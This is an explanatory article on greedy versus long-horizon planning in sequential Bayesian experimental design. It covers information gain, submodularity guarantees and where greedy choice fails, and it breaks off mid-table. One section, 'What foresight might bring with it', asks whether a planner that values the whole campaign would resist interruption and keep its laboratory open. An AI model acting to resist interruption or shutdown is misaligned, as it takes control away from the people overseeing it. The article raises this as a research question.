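# Greedy and long-horizon planning in sequential experimental design

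## How a sequence of experiments is chosen

Experimental design is the branch of statistics concerned with which data to collect. An experimenter usually controls some settings, such as where to place a sensor, what dose to give or which question to ask next in a survey. The choice of these settings is the *design* of the experiment, and a good design yields more knowledge for the same time and money. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, use "experiment" broadly enough to include choosing the path of an aircraft that carries instruments and running a detailed computer simulation to calibrate a simpler one.

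A *campaign* is a series of experiments run to answer one question. In a sequential campaign, the experimenter sees each result before choosing the next design. *Greedy* (or *myopic*) choice picks the experiment with the highest expected value on its own at each step. *Non-myopic* choice also considers how an experiment affects the ones after it. Many studies use greedy choice. According to Huan and colleagues, it is simple to carry out for anyone who can already design a single experiment, and it works even when the number of experiments is unknown.

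### What one experiment should teach

Greedy and long-horizon planning both need a measure of how informative an experiment is. The most common one goes back to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who applied Claude Shannon's information theory to experiments in 1956.

Write $\theta$ for the unknown that the experimenter wants to learn, $\xi$ for the design and $y$ for the result. The *prior* $p(\theta)$ is a probability distribution that describes beliefs about $\theta$ before the experiment. The *likelihood* $p(y\mid\theta,\xi)$ is the probability of each result if $\theta$ were the true value and the experimenter used design $\xi$. Once the result is in, Bayes' rule combines the two into the *posterior*, the updated beliefs:

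$$p(\theta\mid y,\xi)=\frac{p(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta,\xi)}{p(y\mid\xi)}$$

The denominator is the overall probability of the result, averaged over the prior.

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a distribution is. For possibilities with probabilities $p_i$, the entropy in bits is $H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) Entropy is zero when one possibility is certain. Eight equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 3 bits, which is the number of yes/no answers needed to single one out by repeated halving.

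The information gained from a result is the drop in entropy from prior to posterior. Nobody knows the result in advance, so the experimenter averages the drop over all possible results, each weighted by its probability. This average is the *expected information gain* (EIG):

$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi)=\mathbb{E}_{p(y\mid\xi)}\big[\,H[p(\theta)]-H[p(\theta\mid y,\xi)]\,\big]$$

An error-free yes/no test that splits the eight equally likely hypotheses 4 to 4 has an expected information gain (EIG) of 1 bit, because either answer reduces the entropy from 3 bits to 2. A test that singles out one hypothesis from the other seven has a 1/8 chance of finding the right one, which yields the full 3 bits, and a 7/8 chance of ruling out only one, which yields 0.19 bits. Its EIG is 0.54 bits, so it is the worse choice even though its best outcome yields more information.

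Lindley showed that the EIG equals the *mutual information* between the unknown and the result, which gives a second way to calculate it:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi)=H[p(y\mid\xi)]-\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\big[H[p(y\mid\theta,\xi)]\big]$$

The first term measures how unpredictable the result is. The second subtracts the noise, which is the unpredictability that would remain even if $\theta$ were known. Suppose the 4-to-4 test gives the wrong answer one time in ten. Its two answers are still equally likely beforehand, so the first term is 1 bit, but 0.47 bits of that is noise. The EIG falls to 0.53 bits, slightly less than that of the error-free 1-to-7 test.

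Other measures exist, but entropy makes the values of unrelated experiments add up, which matters a good deal for campaigns. Foster (2021), in *Variational, Monte Carlo and Policy-Based Approaches to Bayesian Experimental Design*, gives the example of two unrelated unknowns, each with its own noiseless experiment. Running both should be worth the sum of their separate values. Shannon proved that, under some technical conditions, only measures based on entropy have this property.

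The EIG measures only expected gains in knowledge. *Active Inference with People* (2026) quotes Lindley on experiments whose goal is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world", but a doctor who wants to find the best treatment and also give it to patients needs a payoff that includes how the patients fare. The EIG is also calculated entirely within the experimenter's model, so a bad model can lead to bad experiments. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) describes this dependence as arguably unavoidable, because the reasoning concerns data that do not exist yet.

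### Adding up a campaign

After one experiment the posterior becomes the prior for the next. Let $h_{t-1}$ be the *history*, the designs used and results seen before experiment $t$. The *conditional* EIG of that experiment, $\mathrm{EIG}(\xi_t\mid h_{t-1})$, is the same quantity as before with beliefs updated on the history. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that maps every possible history to the next design. Over a campaign of $T$ experiments, a policy has a total EIG of

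$$\mathrm{EIG}_{\text{total}}(\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{EIG}(\xi_t\mid h_{t-1})\big],\qquad \xi_t=\pi(h_{t-1}),$$

where the expectation averages over the histories that the policy may produce. This is the *chain rule* for information, and the reason for it is simple bookkeeping. If $H_t$ is the entropy after $t$ results, then the whole drop $H_0-H_T$ equals $(H_0-H_1)+(H_1-H_2)+\dots+(H_{T-1}-H_T)$, because every entropy in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Averaging both sides gives the formula. Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Design*, prove it for policies in general.

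Suppose the experimenter tests the eight hypotheses one at a time and stops on finding the right one. The first test has an EIG of 0.54 bits, the second adds 0.52 on average and the third 0.49, for a total of 1.55 bits. Calculating the expected gain for all three tests together gives the same total. The search has a 3/8 probability of finding the right hypothesis, a gain of 3 bits, and a 5/8 probability of leaving five hypotheses, a gain of 0.68 bits. Three tests that each halved the remaining hypotheses would have yielded all 3 bits.

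Maximising each term in turn does not always maximise the sum, because each design affects the history on which every later term depends. Suppose there are two faultless tests for the eight hypotheses, and each divides the other's groups as evenly as the numbers allow. One splits the hypotheses 4 to 4 but destroys the only sample. The other splits them 3 to 5 and leaves the sample intact. A greedy experimenter runs the destructive test first, because it yields 1 bit rather than 0.95, and then has no sample left for the other test. Running the same two tests in the opposite order yields about 1.9 bits.

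A destroyed sample is an example of *carry-over state*, which is anything other than knowledge that one experiment changes for the next. Greedy choice can do worse than planning ahead even without carry-over state. Foster describes a problem in which two tests reveal the answer together, though each is useless alone.

### The best policy

One equation states exactly what greedy choice leaves out. Suppose that $n$ experiments remain and that the history so far is $h$. Let $V_n(h)$ be the information that the best possible policy can expect to gain from those $n$ experiments. Then

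$$V_n(h)=\max_{\xi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\mid h,\xi}\big[\,g(h,\xi,y)+V_{n-1}(h')\,\big],\qquad V_0(h)=0.$$

Here $\xi$ ranges over the designs available at this point, and the expectation averages over the result $y$, using the model's probabilities for $y$ given $h$ and $\xi$. The payoff $g(h,\xi,y)$ is the drop in entropy from the result, so its average is the conditional EIG. The new history $h'$ is $h$ with $(\xi,y)$ added. This equation is a *Bellman recursion*, which defines the value of a campaign in terms of the value of a campaign one experiment shorter. Huan and Marzouk (2016), in *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming*, use a more general version, in which the payoff can include the cost of an experiment and the state includes physical facts as well as beliefs.

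The recursion runs backwards. With one experiment left, $V_0$ is zero and the best design is simply the one with the highest EIG. With two left, the experimenter works out, for each design and each result it might give, what the final experiment would then be worth, and so on back to the start. Greedy choice applies the last-step rule at every step:

$$\xi_{\text{greedy}}=\arg\max_{\xi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\mid h,\xi}\big[\,g(h,\xi,y)\,\big]$$

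Greedy choice drops the term $V_{n-1}$, so it has a *planning horizon* of 1. The horizon is the number of experiments, including the next one, whose payoffs are considered in making the choice. A horizon of 2 or 3 keeps that many steps of the recursion and drops the rest.

Papers use "one-step lookahead" in different senses. In *BINOCULARS for Efficient, Nonmyopic Sequential Experimental Design*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2019) use it to mean a horizon of 1, which is greedy choice. Huan and Marzouk use it for a rule that evaluates one experiment in detail and adds an estimate of the value of everything after it, and they warn that this rule is not greedy.

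Solving the full recursion is feasible only for small problems, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of experiments. With ten designs to choose from and two possible results each, there are 20 possible histories after one experiment and $20^{10}$, about ten trillion, after ten. If the order of the experiments makes no difference, many of these histories lead to the same posterior and can share a calculation, which reduces the count to about 20 million. But most real designs and results are continuous quantities, like a position or a temperature, so the tree has infinitely many branches at the first step. Each branch also needs its own Bayesian update, which often takes a lot of computation.

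Practical non-myopic methods therefore use approximations. Deep adaptive design, for instance, trains a neural network on simulated campaigns to propose designs with a high total EIG. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) also trains a policy on total EIG, so that the policy accounts for long-term effects.

### Adaptivity and foresight

*Adaptivity* means that earlier results influence later designs, and *foresight* means that the choice of earlier experiments takes later ones into account. Shen and Huan (2021), in *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models*, call these properties feedback and lookahead. A method can have either without the other. A *static* (or batch) design fixes all the experiments before any result comes in, so it can coordinate them but cannot adjust them in response to results. Greedy sequential design uses the results so far to choose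 each experiment, but ignores the experiments that will follow.

An example from Foster and colleagues separates the value of foresight from the value of adaptivity. The task is to place two breaks on a line so that the three pieces are as equal as possible. A greedy planner puts the first break in the middle and the second at one quarter or three quarters, while the best plan puts them at one third and two thirds. Now suppose a point is hidden on the line, with every position equally likely, and each break reveals whether the point is to its left or right. The planned breaks, fixed in advance, yield 1.58 bits. A greedy experimenter who sees the first answer before placing the second break halves the line, then halves the half that contains the point, and gets 2 bits, the most that two yes/no answers can yield. Adaptivity is worth more than foresight on this problem, but less with the destructive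 test.

| Method | Earlier results shape later designs | Later experiments shape earlier designs | Hidden point, two breaks | Destructive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | No | Yes | 1.58 bits | 1.91 bits |
| Greedy adaptive | Yes | No | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Non-myopic adaptive | Yes | Yes | 2 bits | 1.91 bits |

The method in the bottom row never does worse than the others, and Shen and Huan show why this holds in general. A static design is a policy that ignores earlier results, and greedy choice also produces a policy. The best policy overall is therefore at least as good as either, though not always better, provided that someone can find it and the model is right. Huan and colleagues explain that in linear models with Gaussian noise, the results shift the estimate but don't change its uncertainty, so for information gain a well-planned static design does as well as any adaptive one.

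### What foresight might bring with it

Research on sequential design borrows many of its terms from reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn to act for reward. Shen and Huan call the experimenter an agent, the design its action and the information gained its reward. A greedy rule is also an agent in this broad sense, so the term doesn't distinguish greedy methods from those that plan ahead.

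From here on, "agent-like" has a stronger meaning. A planner is agent-like to the extent that it chooses means for the sake of later ends, bases its choices on the situation they will leave behind, and resists interruption. A planner that maximises the term $V_{n-1}$ has the first two properties almost by definition. It will accept a dull experiment now to make a better one possible later, and it will place value on an intact sample or an unspent budget. If someone ends the campaign early, the remaining value is lost, and a greedy rule has no term for that loss. But a planner that does have such a term can resist interruption only if some available choice affects whether the campaign continues and its model represents that effect.

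This leaves two questions. The first is how much planning ahead improves results. The theory guarantees only that it does no harm when the planning is perfect and the model is correct. *PASOA* (2024) reports that non-myopic methods do not always outperform myopic ones in practice, and Jiang and colleagues caution that planning too far ahead with a wrong model can make results worse. The second question is whether a planner that values the whole campaign also acquires agent-like properties, including a reason to keep its own laboratory open.

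## The case for choosing only the next experiment

Defenders of greedy choice accept that it ignores how an experiment helps later ones. They argue that for a large class of problems one can prove in advance a limit on the resulting loss, and that the method's practical advantages make up for it. These problems have diminishing returns, meaning that an experiment is worth less as results come in.

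### Diminishing returns

Suppose an engineer places sensors in a building one at a time and learns after placing each one whether it works. A sensor in the corridor covers a lot of new area if it is the first, and less if working sensors already cover the rooms on either side. If those neighbouring sensors are faulty, the corridor sensor covers as much new area as it would have if placed first, but no more.

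Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, turned this pattern into a definition. Let $f$ be the payoff of a campaign, such as the area covered, and let $\Delta(\xi\mid h)$ be the expected increase in $f$ from running experiment $\xi$ after history $h$. The payoff is *adaptive submodular* if

$$\Delta(\xi\mid h)\;\ge\;\Delta(\xi\mid h')$$

for every experiment $\xi$ not yet run and every history $h'$ that extends $h$ with further experiments and results. The condition is strict, because it must hold for every possible run of results and not only on average. Golovin and Krause also assume that no experiment lowers the expected payoff.

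Under these two conditions, $k$ greedy experiments achieve on average at least $1-1/e$ (about 63%) of what the best policy achieves with $k$ experiments.

1. Stop the greedy campaign after some number of experiments, and imagine running the best policy from its beginning on top of it. Extra experiments never lower the expected payoff, so the combined campaign is worth at least as much as the best policy alone.
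2. The best policy's $k$ experiments must therefore add at least the current gap, which is the best policy's value minus the greedy value so far.
3. Because returns diminish, each of those $k$ experiments would add at least as much if run right now. The greedy choice adds the most of any experiment available now, so $k$ times its expected gain is at least the gap.
4. Each greedy experiment therefore closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap. After $k$ of them, at most $(1-1/k)^k$ of the gap is left, which is always less than $1/e$, or 37%.

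With ten experiments the remainder is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, so greedy choice achieves at least 65% of what the best policy does. The same argument applies when the greedy campaign runs more experiments than the best policy. Twenty greedy experiments achieve at least 86% of what the best policy achieves with ten, so if experiments are cheap, running more of them may be easier than planning.

Greedy choice often does much better than the guaranteed 63%, but no algorithm with a reasonable running time can guarantee more for the whole class unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Golovin and Krause cite a proof of this by Uriel Feige, which holds even when nothing is uncertain. They also show that without diminishing returns, under similar assumptions, no such algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimum. A planner may still do well on a particular problem of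 that kind, but it has no general guarantee either.

Many problems have returns that almost diminish, and a graded version of the guarantee covers them. Only step 3 uses adaptive submodularity. The *adaptive submodularity ratio* $\gamma$ compares a policy's total expected gain with the sum of the expected gains from running each of its experiments immediately, weighted by the probability that the policy runs it. It is the largest number, up to 1, for which this sum is at least $\gamma$ times the total expected gain for every history and every policy of up to $k$ experiments. Each greedy experiment then closes at least $\gamma/k$ of the gap, and the guarantee becomes $1-e^{-\gamma}$, which is 63% for $\gamma=1$ and 39% for $\gamma=0.5$. For Foster's two tests that are informative only together, $\gamma$ is 0, so nothing is guaranteed. For a real problem, $\gamma$ is hard to find because its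 definition covers every history and every such policy.

### Halving the hypotheses

Information measured in bits is not adaptive submodular in general, even when tests make no errors. Suppose eight hypotheses are equally likely and a test shows whether a particular one is true. The test's EIG is 0.54 bits at the start, but if other tests then rule out everything except that hypothesis and one other, its EIG rises to 1 bit. So the 63% guarantee does not automatically apply to a campaign's total EIG. It does apply in some models, such as a network of temperature sensors with Gaussian noise. There, the remaining uncertainty depends on which sensors report but not on their readings, and Golovin and Krause show that the reduction in entropy is adaptive submodular even if sensors fail at random.

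For error-free tests, measuring progress by the probability of the hypotheses eliminated avoids the problem. A yes/no test that divides the remaining probability into parts $a$ and $b$ eliminates $2ab/(a+b)$ on average. For the test above, this value falls from 0.22 at the start to 0.125 when only two hypotheses are left, whereas the EIG rose. The greedy choice stays the same, because the most even split available maximises both quantities.

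*Generalised binary search* is the rule of always choosing the test that splits the remaining probability most evenly. Its guarantee concerns the average number of tests needed to identify the true hypothesis. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, give it as

$$\text{cost of greedy}\;\le\;\Big(\ln\frac{1}{p_{\min}}+1\Big)\times\text{cost of the best policy},$$

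where $p_{\min}$ is the prior probability of the least likely hypothesis.

With 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, the factor is $\ln 1000+1$, or about 7.9. Any policy needs at least about 10 yes/no tests on average to identify the correct hypothesis. If some policy can average 10 with the available tests, the upper bound for greedy choice is an average of about 79. This is a weak guarantee, though still better than ruling out hypotheses one at a time, which takes about 500 tests.

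Greedy choice can perform far better in practice than its bound guarantees. In *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover*, Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan (2022) tested the greedy rule on identifying a toxin by checking symptoms one at a time, using a database of 415 toxins and 79 symptoms. For the roughly 400 toxins left after they removed duplicates, the bound allows a factor of 7. Greedy choice came within 0.03% of a lower limit that no policy can beat. When they kept only 15 symptoms, chosen at random, it was at most 4% above the limit. The data may favor the method somewhat, since the researchers filled in unknown symptoms at random, which tends to create even splits. Still, the gap between 4% and a factor of 7 suggests that the bound is a poor guide to typical performance.

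Golovin, Krause and Ray derived the bound from a general theorem about adaptive submodular payoffs, but in 2017 Feng Nan and Venkatesh Saligrama found an error in the theorem's proof. Golovin and Krause then published a weaker version, with the logarithm squared. *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) disproved both versions with a problem of four tests of unequal cost. Both versions imply that greedy choice is optimal on this problem, but it costs 15% more than the best policy. Al-Thani and colleagues proved a bound that does hold in general, about four times as large as the original. For 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, it gives a factor of 32.

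The figure of 7.9 still holds because it has a separate proof. Adler and Heeringa (2005), in *Approximating Optimal Decision Trees*, show that greedy halving needs on average at most $\ln n+1$ times as many tests as the best policy for $n$ equally likely hypotheses and yes/no tests. They divide each greedy test's contribution to that average among the pairs of hypotheses it separates, then regroup the pairs by which test of the best policy separates them. Li, Liang and Mussmann (2019), in *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation for Uniform Decision Tree*, prove a logarithmic bound with larger constants for unequal probabilities. They also show that when the hypotheses are equally likely, the factor shrinks as the number of tests the best policy needs increases. If that number grows like a power of $n$, greedy choice stays within a constant factor of the best policy.

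### When tests make errors

If repeating a test gives an independent result each time, the experimenter can deal with errors by repeating it until the majority answer is reliable. *Persistent* noise is harder to deal with because repeating the test gives the same result. For example, a patient with an unusual form of a disease lacks the same symptom however often the doctor checks.

Golovin, Krause and Ray convert a problem with persistent noise into one without noise. Suppose exactly one of 20 tests gives the wrong answer, and nobody knows which. They replace each hypothesis with 20 copies, one for each test that might be wrong. Each copy determines the result of every test, and the task becomes finding which group of copies contains the truth. But generalised binary search uses tests to distinguish copies of the same hypothesis, and greedily maximising information gain about the groups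 can miss tests that are useful only in combination. Either rule can require many times as many tests as the optimal policy.

Their remedy is a different payoff, called EC² ("equivalence class edge cutting"). A line connects every two hypotheses in different groups, and its weight is the product of their probabilities. A result cuts a line if it rules out the hypothesis at either end. The greedy rule picks the test with the highest expected weight of lines cut per unit of cost, and the campaign ends when no lines are left.

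A small example shows why this helps. Group A contains the hypotheses A1 and A2, group B contains B1 and B2, and all four are equally likely. A line joins each hypothesis in A to each in B, making four lines. One test separates A1 and B1 from A2 and B2, and another separates A1 and B2 from A2 and B1. Each test alone gives zero bits about the group, but together they identify it, so a rule based on information about the group assigns no value to running either one first. EC² credits whichever test comes first with cutting three of the four lines, and the other test then cuts the last one, so the credit diminishes, as the theory requires. A greedy rule with a well-chosen payoff can therefore provide some of the benefit of planning ahead.

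Golovin and colleagues prove that the EC² payoff is adaptive submodular. They conclude that greedily maximizing it costs at most $2\ln(1/p_{\min})+1$ times the optimum, but this bound rests on the flawed theorem. The payoff appears to meet the conditions of Al-Thani and colleagues' result, which would give a factor of $4(1+2\ln(1/p_{\min}))$ instead. Here $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the least likely copy, so noise loosens the bound. With 1,000 equally likely hypotheses and 20 equally likely copies of each, the original factor is about 21 and the repaired one would be about 83.

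Greedy information gain often does well despite having no such guarantee. Golovin and colleagues simulated people choosing between lotteries and tried to identify which of four economic theories had generated the choices. A fast approximation of EC² found the right theory more often than information gain when the theories' parameters were known, but information gain did slightly better when they were uncertain. Both methods beat random questions. Generalised binary search did worse than random questions when the parameters were known.

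*Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) identifies conditions under which greedy information gain is provably close to the best policy even with persistent noise. The main one is *separability* of the noise, which roughly means that the noisy results must still differ enough to tell apart the cases that clean results would distinguish. The paper also gives examples in which the greedy rule fails to pick informative tests because separability is too low.

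### Practical advantages

The greedy rule doesn't use the campaign's length, so its 63% guarantee holds wherever the campaign stops. If the money runs out after seven experiments, the experimenter has on average at least 63% of what the best seven-experiment policy would have achieved. A plan made for thirty experiments has no such guarantee if it is cut off after seven. In the example of the hidden point on a line, the difference is small. If the campaign stops after one break, the static plan has yielded 0.92 bits and greedy choice 1 bit.

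Greedy choice also relies less on simulated futures. It uses the model to predict only one result before the real one is observed. To value a plan of ten experiments, the model must predict the tenth result after nine others that it has also predicted, so its errors have more chances to affect the choice. For this reason, Jiang and colleagues warn about planning too far ahead with a wrong model. The advantage is only a matter of degree, because a long-horizon policy can also update on real results, and a bad model can also distort a one-step calculation.

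A greedy experimenter can justify each choice by comparing the expected one-step gain of each experiment. For example, the chosen test might have an expected gain of 0.8 bits and the next best 0.7, and a colleague with the same model can recompute both. If the payoff is adaptive submodular, these gains also limit how much planning could still gain. Golovin and Krause prove that no policy with $k$ experiments left can expect to add more than the sum of the $k$ largest one-step gains, so planning ahead can help little when that sum is small.

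The calculations are also fast. When returns diminish, an experiment's value can't rise above what was computed earlier, so the experimenter can skip recalculating any experiment whose old value is already below the best current one. On data from 357 traffic sensors along a California highway, this shortcut reduced the number of calculations by a factor of 30 or more.

### What the guarantees assume

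The guarantees require a correct or nearly correct model. Golovin and Krause show how the 63% guarantee declines as the prior gets worse. If the assumed probabilities all lie between 0.8 and 1.2 times the true ones, it falls to 49%. If the truth has zero probability under the model, there is no guarantee.

The theorems require every experiment to cost the same, or at least each to have a fixed cost that simply adds to the total. When costs differ, the greedy rule picks the experiment with the highest expected benefit per unit of cost. The theorems do not cover cases where the cost of an experiment depends on the one before it, as when a survey ship's next measurement costs more the farther the site is from the last one.

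Finally, the experiments must not change what they measure or what the experimenter can do next. Golovin and Krause note that adaptive submodularity does not directly address problems in which an action alters the underlying state. In the destructive test, which violates this assumption, greedy choice gets 1 bit out of a possible 1.91, or 52%, which is below the 63% floor.

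## Where greedy choice performs badly

Greedy choice does badly on the destructive test because the first experiment uses up the sample. It can also do badly when the experiments change nothing physical, because some experiments are informative only in combination, and sometimes the best single experiment leaves possibilities that the next one cannot separate well. And if the goal is a better decision rather than more information, one noisy reading may be almost useless even though sixteen would help a lot.

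### Experiments that work only together

Suppose an experimenter wants to learn $z$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and has time for two tests. Test A returns $r$, a random bit independent of $z$. Test B returns $z$ XOR $r$, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. Test C returns $z$ but is wrong one time in ten, independently on each run. The table gives each test's EIG about $z$, in bits.

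| Test | Run first | Run after C | Run after A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: reads $r$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: reads $z$ XOR $r$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C: reads $z$ with 10% errors | 0.531 | 0.211 | 0.531 |

B alone gives no information about $z$, because its result is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever $z$ is. C yields 0.531 bits, like the earlier 4-to-4 test with the same error rate, so the greedy experimenter starts with C. Neither A nor B alone would give any information at the second step either, so the experimenter runs C again. The two readings agree with probability $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$, which leaves 0.095 bits of uncertainty, and disagree with probability 0.18, which leaves the full 1 bit. The average remaining uncertainty is $0.82\times0.095+0.18\times1=0.258$ bits, so the greedy campaign gains 0.742 bits. Running A and then B gains 1 bit, because $r$ and the result of B together determine $z$.

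If C is available only once, the greedy campaign stays at 0.531 bits. If C can be repeated, a greedy experimenter never runs A, because A is worth nothing on its own however many readings of C came before it. Three readings of C yield 0.862 bits, less than A and B yield in two tests. Greedy choice would do better without C, because A and B would then tie at zero and running either one would make the other worth a full bit.

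Greedy choice fails here because the experimenter counts only information about $z$. If the experimenter counts information about $z$ and $r$ together, A and B each give 1 bit at the start and C still gives 0.531. Greedy choice then runs A and B, in either order, and learns $z$. But this remedy requires knowing which other unknowns matter. If there is also a test D that reads another unrelated bit, and the experimenter counts information about that bit too, D ties with A and B. The experimenter may then run A and D and learn nothing about $z$.

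Golovin and colleagues show that two greedy rules can need far more tests than the optimal policy. In one example, there are $n$ equally likely hypotheses, each test checks one of them, and the only question is whether the last one is true. Checking the last hypothesis would answer the question immediately, but generalised binary search rates all the tests equally because each is expected to rule out the same number of hypotheses. If it takes them in order, it needs about $n/2$ tests on average. Golovin and colleagues also construct problems where a greedy rule that counts only information about the question itself needs on the order of $n/\log n$ times as many tests as the optimal policy.

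Their own payoff, EC², leads to the right test in the example with $n$ hypotheses but doesn't solve the problem with test C. Under EC², A or B cuts 75% of the weight of the lines, as in the earlier example with two groups, but C cuts 91%, so a greedy experimenter still starts with C and then repeats it. Two readings of C cut over 99% of the weight, an excellent result by that measure, but they give the same 0.742 bits as before. Diminishing returns guarantee that greedy choice does well on the payoff itself, which may not be exactly what the experimenter cares about.

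Economists have studied a similar problem in research communities. *Complementary Information and Learning Traps* (Liang and Mu, 2018) models a sequence of short-lived agents who each choose one source of information, use it to predict an unknown, and pass on what they learned. None of them has a stake in later predictions, so the community chooses greedily. In the long run it either learns as fast as possible or gets stuck on inferior sources, depending on how the sources complement each other. Researchers who each had one test and wanted to know $z$ would get stuck, because each would run C and nobody would publish a reading of $r$.

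### Dividing the search space badly

Greedy halving was the best possible strategy for finding the hidden point on a line because each half was a smaller copy of the original problem. With a slightly different kind of measurement, the remaining problem is no longer a smaller copy of the original.

Foster and colleagues consider a source hidden on a line, with a standard normal prior on its position. The experimenter can measure the signal at two places. The signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a reading carries information about how far away the source is but not which side it is on. Greedy choice takes the first reading at 0, the most informative place. Because the prior is symmetric, the second reading is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The policy they trained with deep adaptive design takes the first reading near −0.4 and always takes the second to its right.

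A simplified calculation suggests why this is better. Imagine that the first reading gives the distance exactly, and that the distance is 1. From 0, the source could be at −1 or 1, and the two are equally likely. From −0.4, it could be at −1.4 or 0.6. The prior density is 2.2 times as high at 0.6, so the source is there with a probability of 69%. At a distance of 2 the probability that it is on the right rises to 83%. The signal also changes fastest close to the source, so the second reading teaches more if it is near the right candidate. After a first reading at 0, any guess about the side is wrong half the time. Moving the first reading to −0.4 gives up a little information at once and makes the guess much better. (Starting at 0.4 and searching to the left would do just as well.)

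The trained policy achieved a higher total EIG over the two measurements than greedy choice did. Foster and colleagues could calculate the greedy designs exactly in this small problem, so the difference must come from the greedy rule itself. On larger problems, greedy methods usually work with an approximate posterior, and Foster and colleagues suggest that poor approximations are another reason why their trained policies often do better.

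### Sensors that have to travel

The most obvious risk for greedy choice is state that carries over from one experiment to the next, and the position of a moving sensor is a common example. Huan and Marzouk simulated a vehicle that searches for the source of a chemical leak. The vehicle moves along a line and takes one reading at time 1 and another at time 2. It starts at position 5.5, while the prior for the source is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 2. The air is calm until the first reading. A wind then starts and carries the whole plume 10 units to the right by the second reading. The experimenter knows all this in advance.

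The score is the information gained, in nats, minus a penalty for each experiment. The penalty is 0.1 plus 0.1 times the square of the distance moved, and the vehicle can move at most 3 units at a time. Greedy choice generally sends the vehicle left for the first reading, because the plume is there, and the vehicle then has to follow the plume to the right. The planned policy usually moves right immediately, which gives a worse first reading but a better position for the second. Starting early also reduces the movement penalty, which is 0.4 for one move of 2 units but 0.2 in total for two moves of 1 unit.

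Over 1,000 simulated campaigns, the planned policy scored 0.15 on average and greedy choice scored 0.07, each with a standard error of 0.02. The roughly twofold ratio is misleading because every score includes a fixed deduction of 0.2, whatever the vehicle does. Without that deduction, the scores would be 0.35 and 0.27.

Huan and Marzouk then gave the vehicle a second sensor with much less noise, which it can use only if the posterior variance is below 3. The prior variance is 4, so the first reading must lower it enough to qualify. The planned policy now sends the vehicle left, towards the plume, despite the larger penalty for movement. About 55% of its campaigns qualified for the precise sensor, compared with 8% for a static design. The qualifying campaigns scored 0.51 on average, and the rest scored −0.01. Overall, the planned policy scored 0.26 and the static design 0.15.

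Huan and Marzouk did not compare greedy choice on this version, but it would probably do reasonably well. A greedy experimenter faces the same first decision as before and so also goes left, which is the correct direction this time. Carry-over state hurts greedy choice only when the best position for the current experiment is a bad one for later experiments.

Shen and Huan moved the search to a two-dimensional square, with the sensor starting in the centre and the source equally likely to be anywhere. In their first problem there is no wind, and the source switches on only after the first reading, so that reading cannot detect it. Moving the sensor is penalised, so the greedy experimenter leaves it in the centre. The planned policy uses that turn to move the sensor towards a corner.

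Corners are good places for the sensor because a reading of a diffusing chemical shows how far away the source is but not in which direction. The possible locations form an arc around the sensor, and on average the arc covers the least area when the sensor is in a corner. Each side of the square is 1 unit long, and one move can change each coordinate by at most 0.25. A sensor that stayed in the centre can get only halfway to a corner before the second reading, but one that has already moved towards it can get close. In one simulated campaign, the early move lowered the score by 0.04, but the planned policy finished with 2.94, compared with 2.02 for greedy choice. The average advantage over 10,000 campaigns was much smaller, because a corner is a poor place for the sensor when the source is far from it.

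The second problem adds a wind that grows stronger towards the upper right, and movement is free. The best place for a single early reading is towards the lower left, so the greedy experimenter goes there. Later the upper right becomes more informative, and the planned and static designs both head there from the start. The third problem has four readings, and the strength and width of the source are also unknown. The planned and static designs both begin by moving to the lower right, which narrows the possible locations to a half circle, while the greedy first move leaves a full circle.

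| Problem | Greedy | Static | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and Marzouk, wind after first reading | 0.07 | not compared | 0.15 |
| Huan and Marzouk, precise sensor | not compared | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Shen and Huan, source off at first | 0.552 | not compared | 0.615 |
| Shen and Huan, growing wind | 1.178 | 1.264 | 1.344 |
| Shen and Huan, four readings | 3.057 | 2.856 | 3.435 |

Static design does better than greedy choice with two readings in a growing wind, but worse with four readings and more unknowns. This is roughly as expected, since more readings give more chances to react to results. In Shen and Huan's problems, the planned policy scores 11% to 14% higher than greedy choice. Both pairs of researchers designed their problems to highlight the value of planning, so these figures are weak evidence of how much planning gains on a typical problem.

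### When one reading is worth almost nothing

So far the payoff has been information, sometimes minus costs. Often, though, the experimenter wants to make a decision, such as which of several treatments to adopt. The value of a reading is then how much it improves the expected outcome of that decision, so a reading that cannot change the decision has no value, however informative it is.

Suppose the standard treatment has a known effect, which we set to 0. The effect of a new treatment is uncertain, with a prior mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. Each trial of the new treatment gives its true effect plus noise with a standard deviation of 4. After $n$ trials, the experimenter adopts whichever treatment then has the higher expected effect. Before the trials, the future estimate of the new treatment's effect has a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation $s_n=\sqrt{n/(n+16)}$.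 The expected benefit of a block of $n$ trials is therefore

$$v(n)=s_n\,\varphi(1/s_n)-\Phi(-1/s_n),$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The information gained about the effect of the new treatment is $\tfrac12\log_2(1+n/16)$ bits.

| Trials | Benefit to the decision | Benefit per trial | Bits gained | Bits per trial |
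|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.04 | 0.044 |
| 4 | 0.0020 | 0.0005 | 0.16 | 0.040 |
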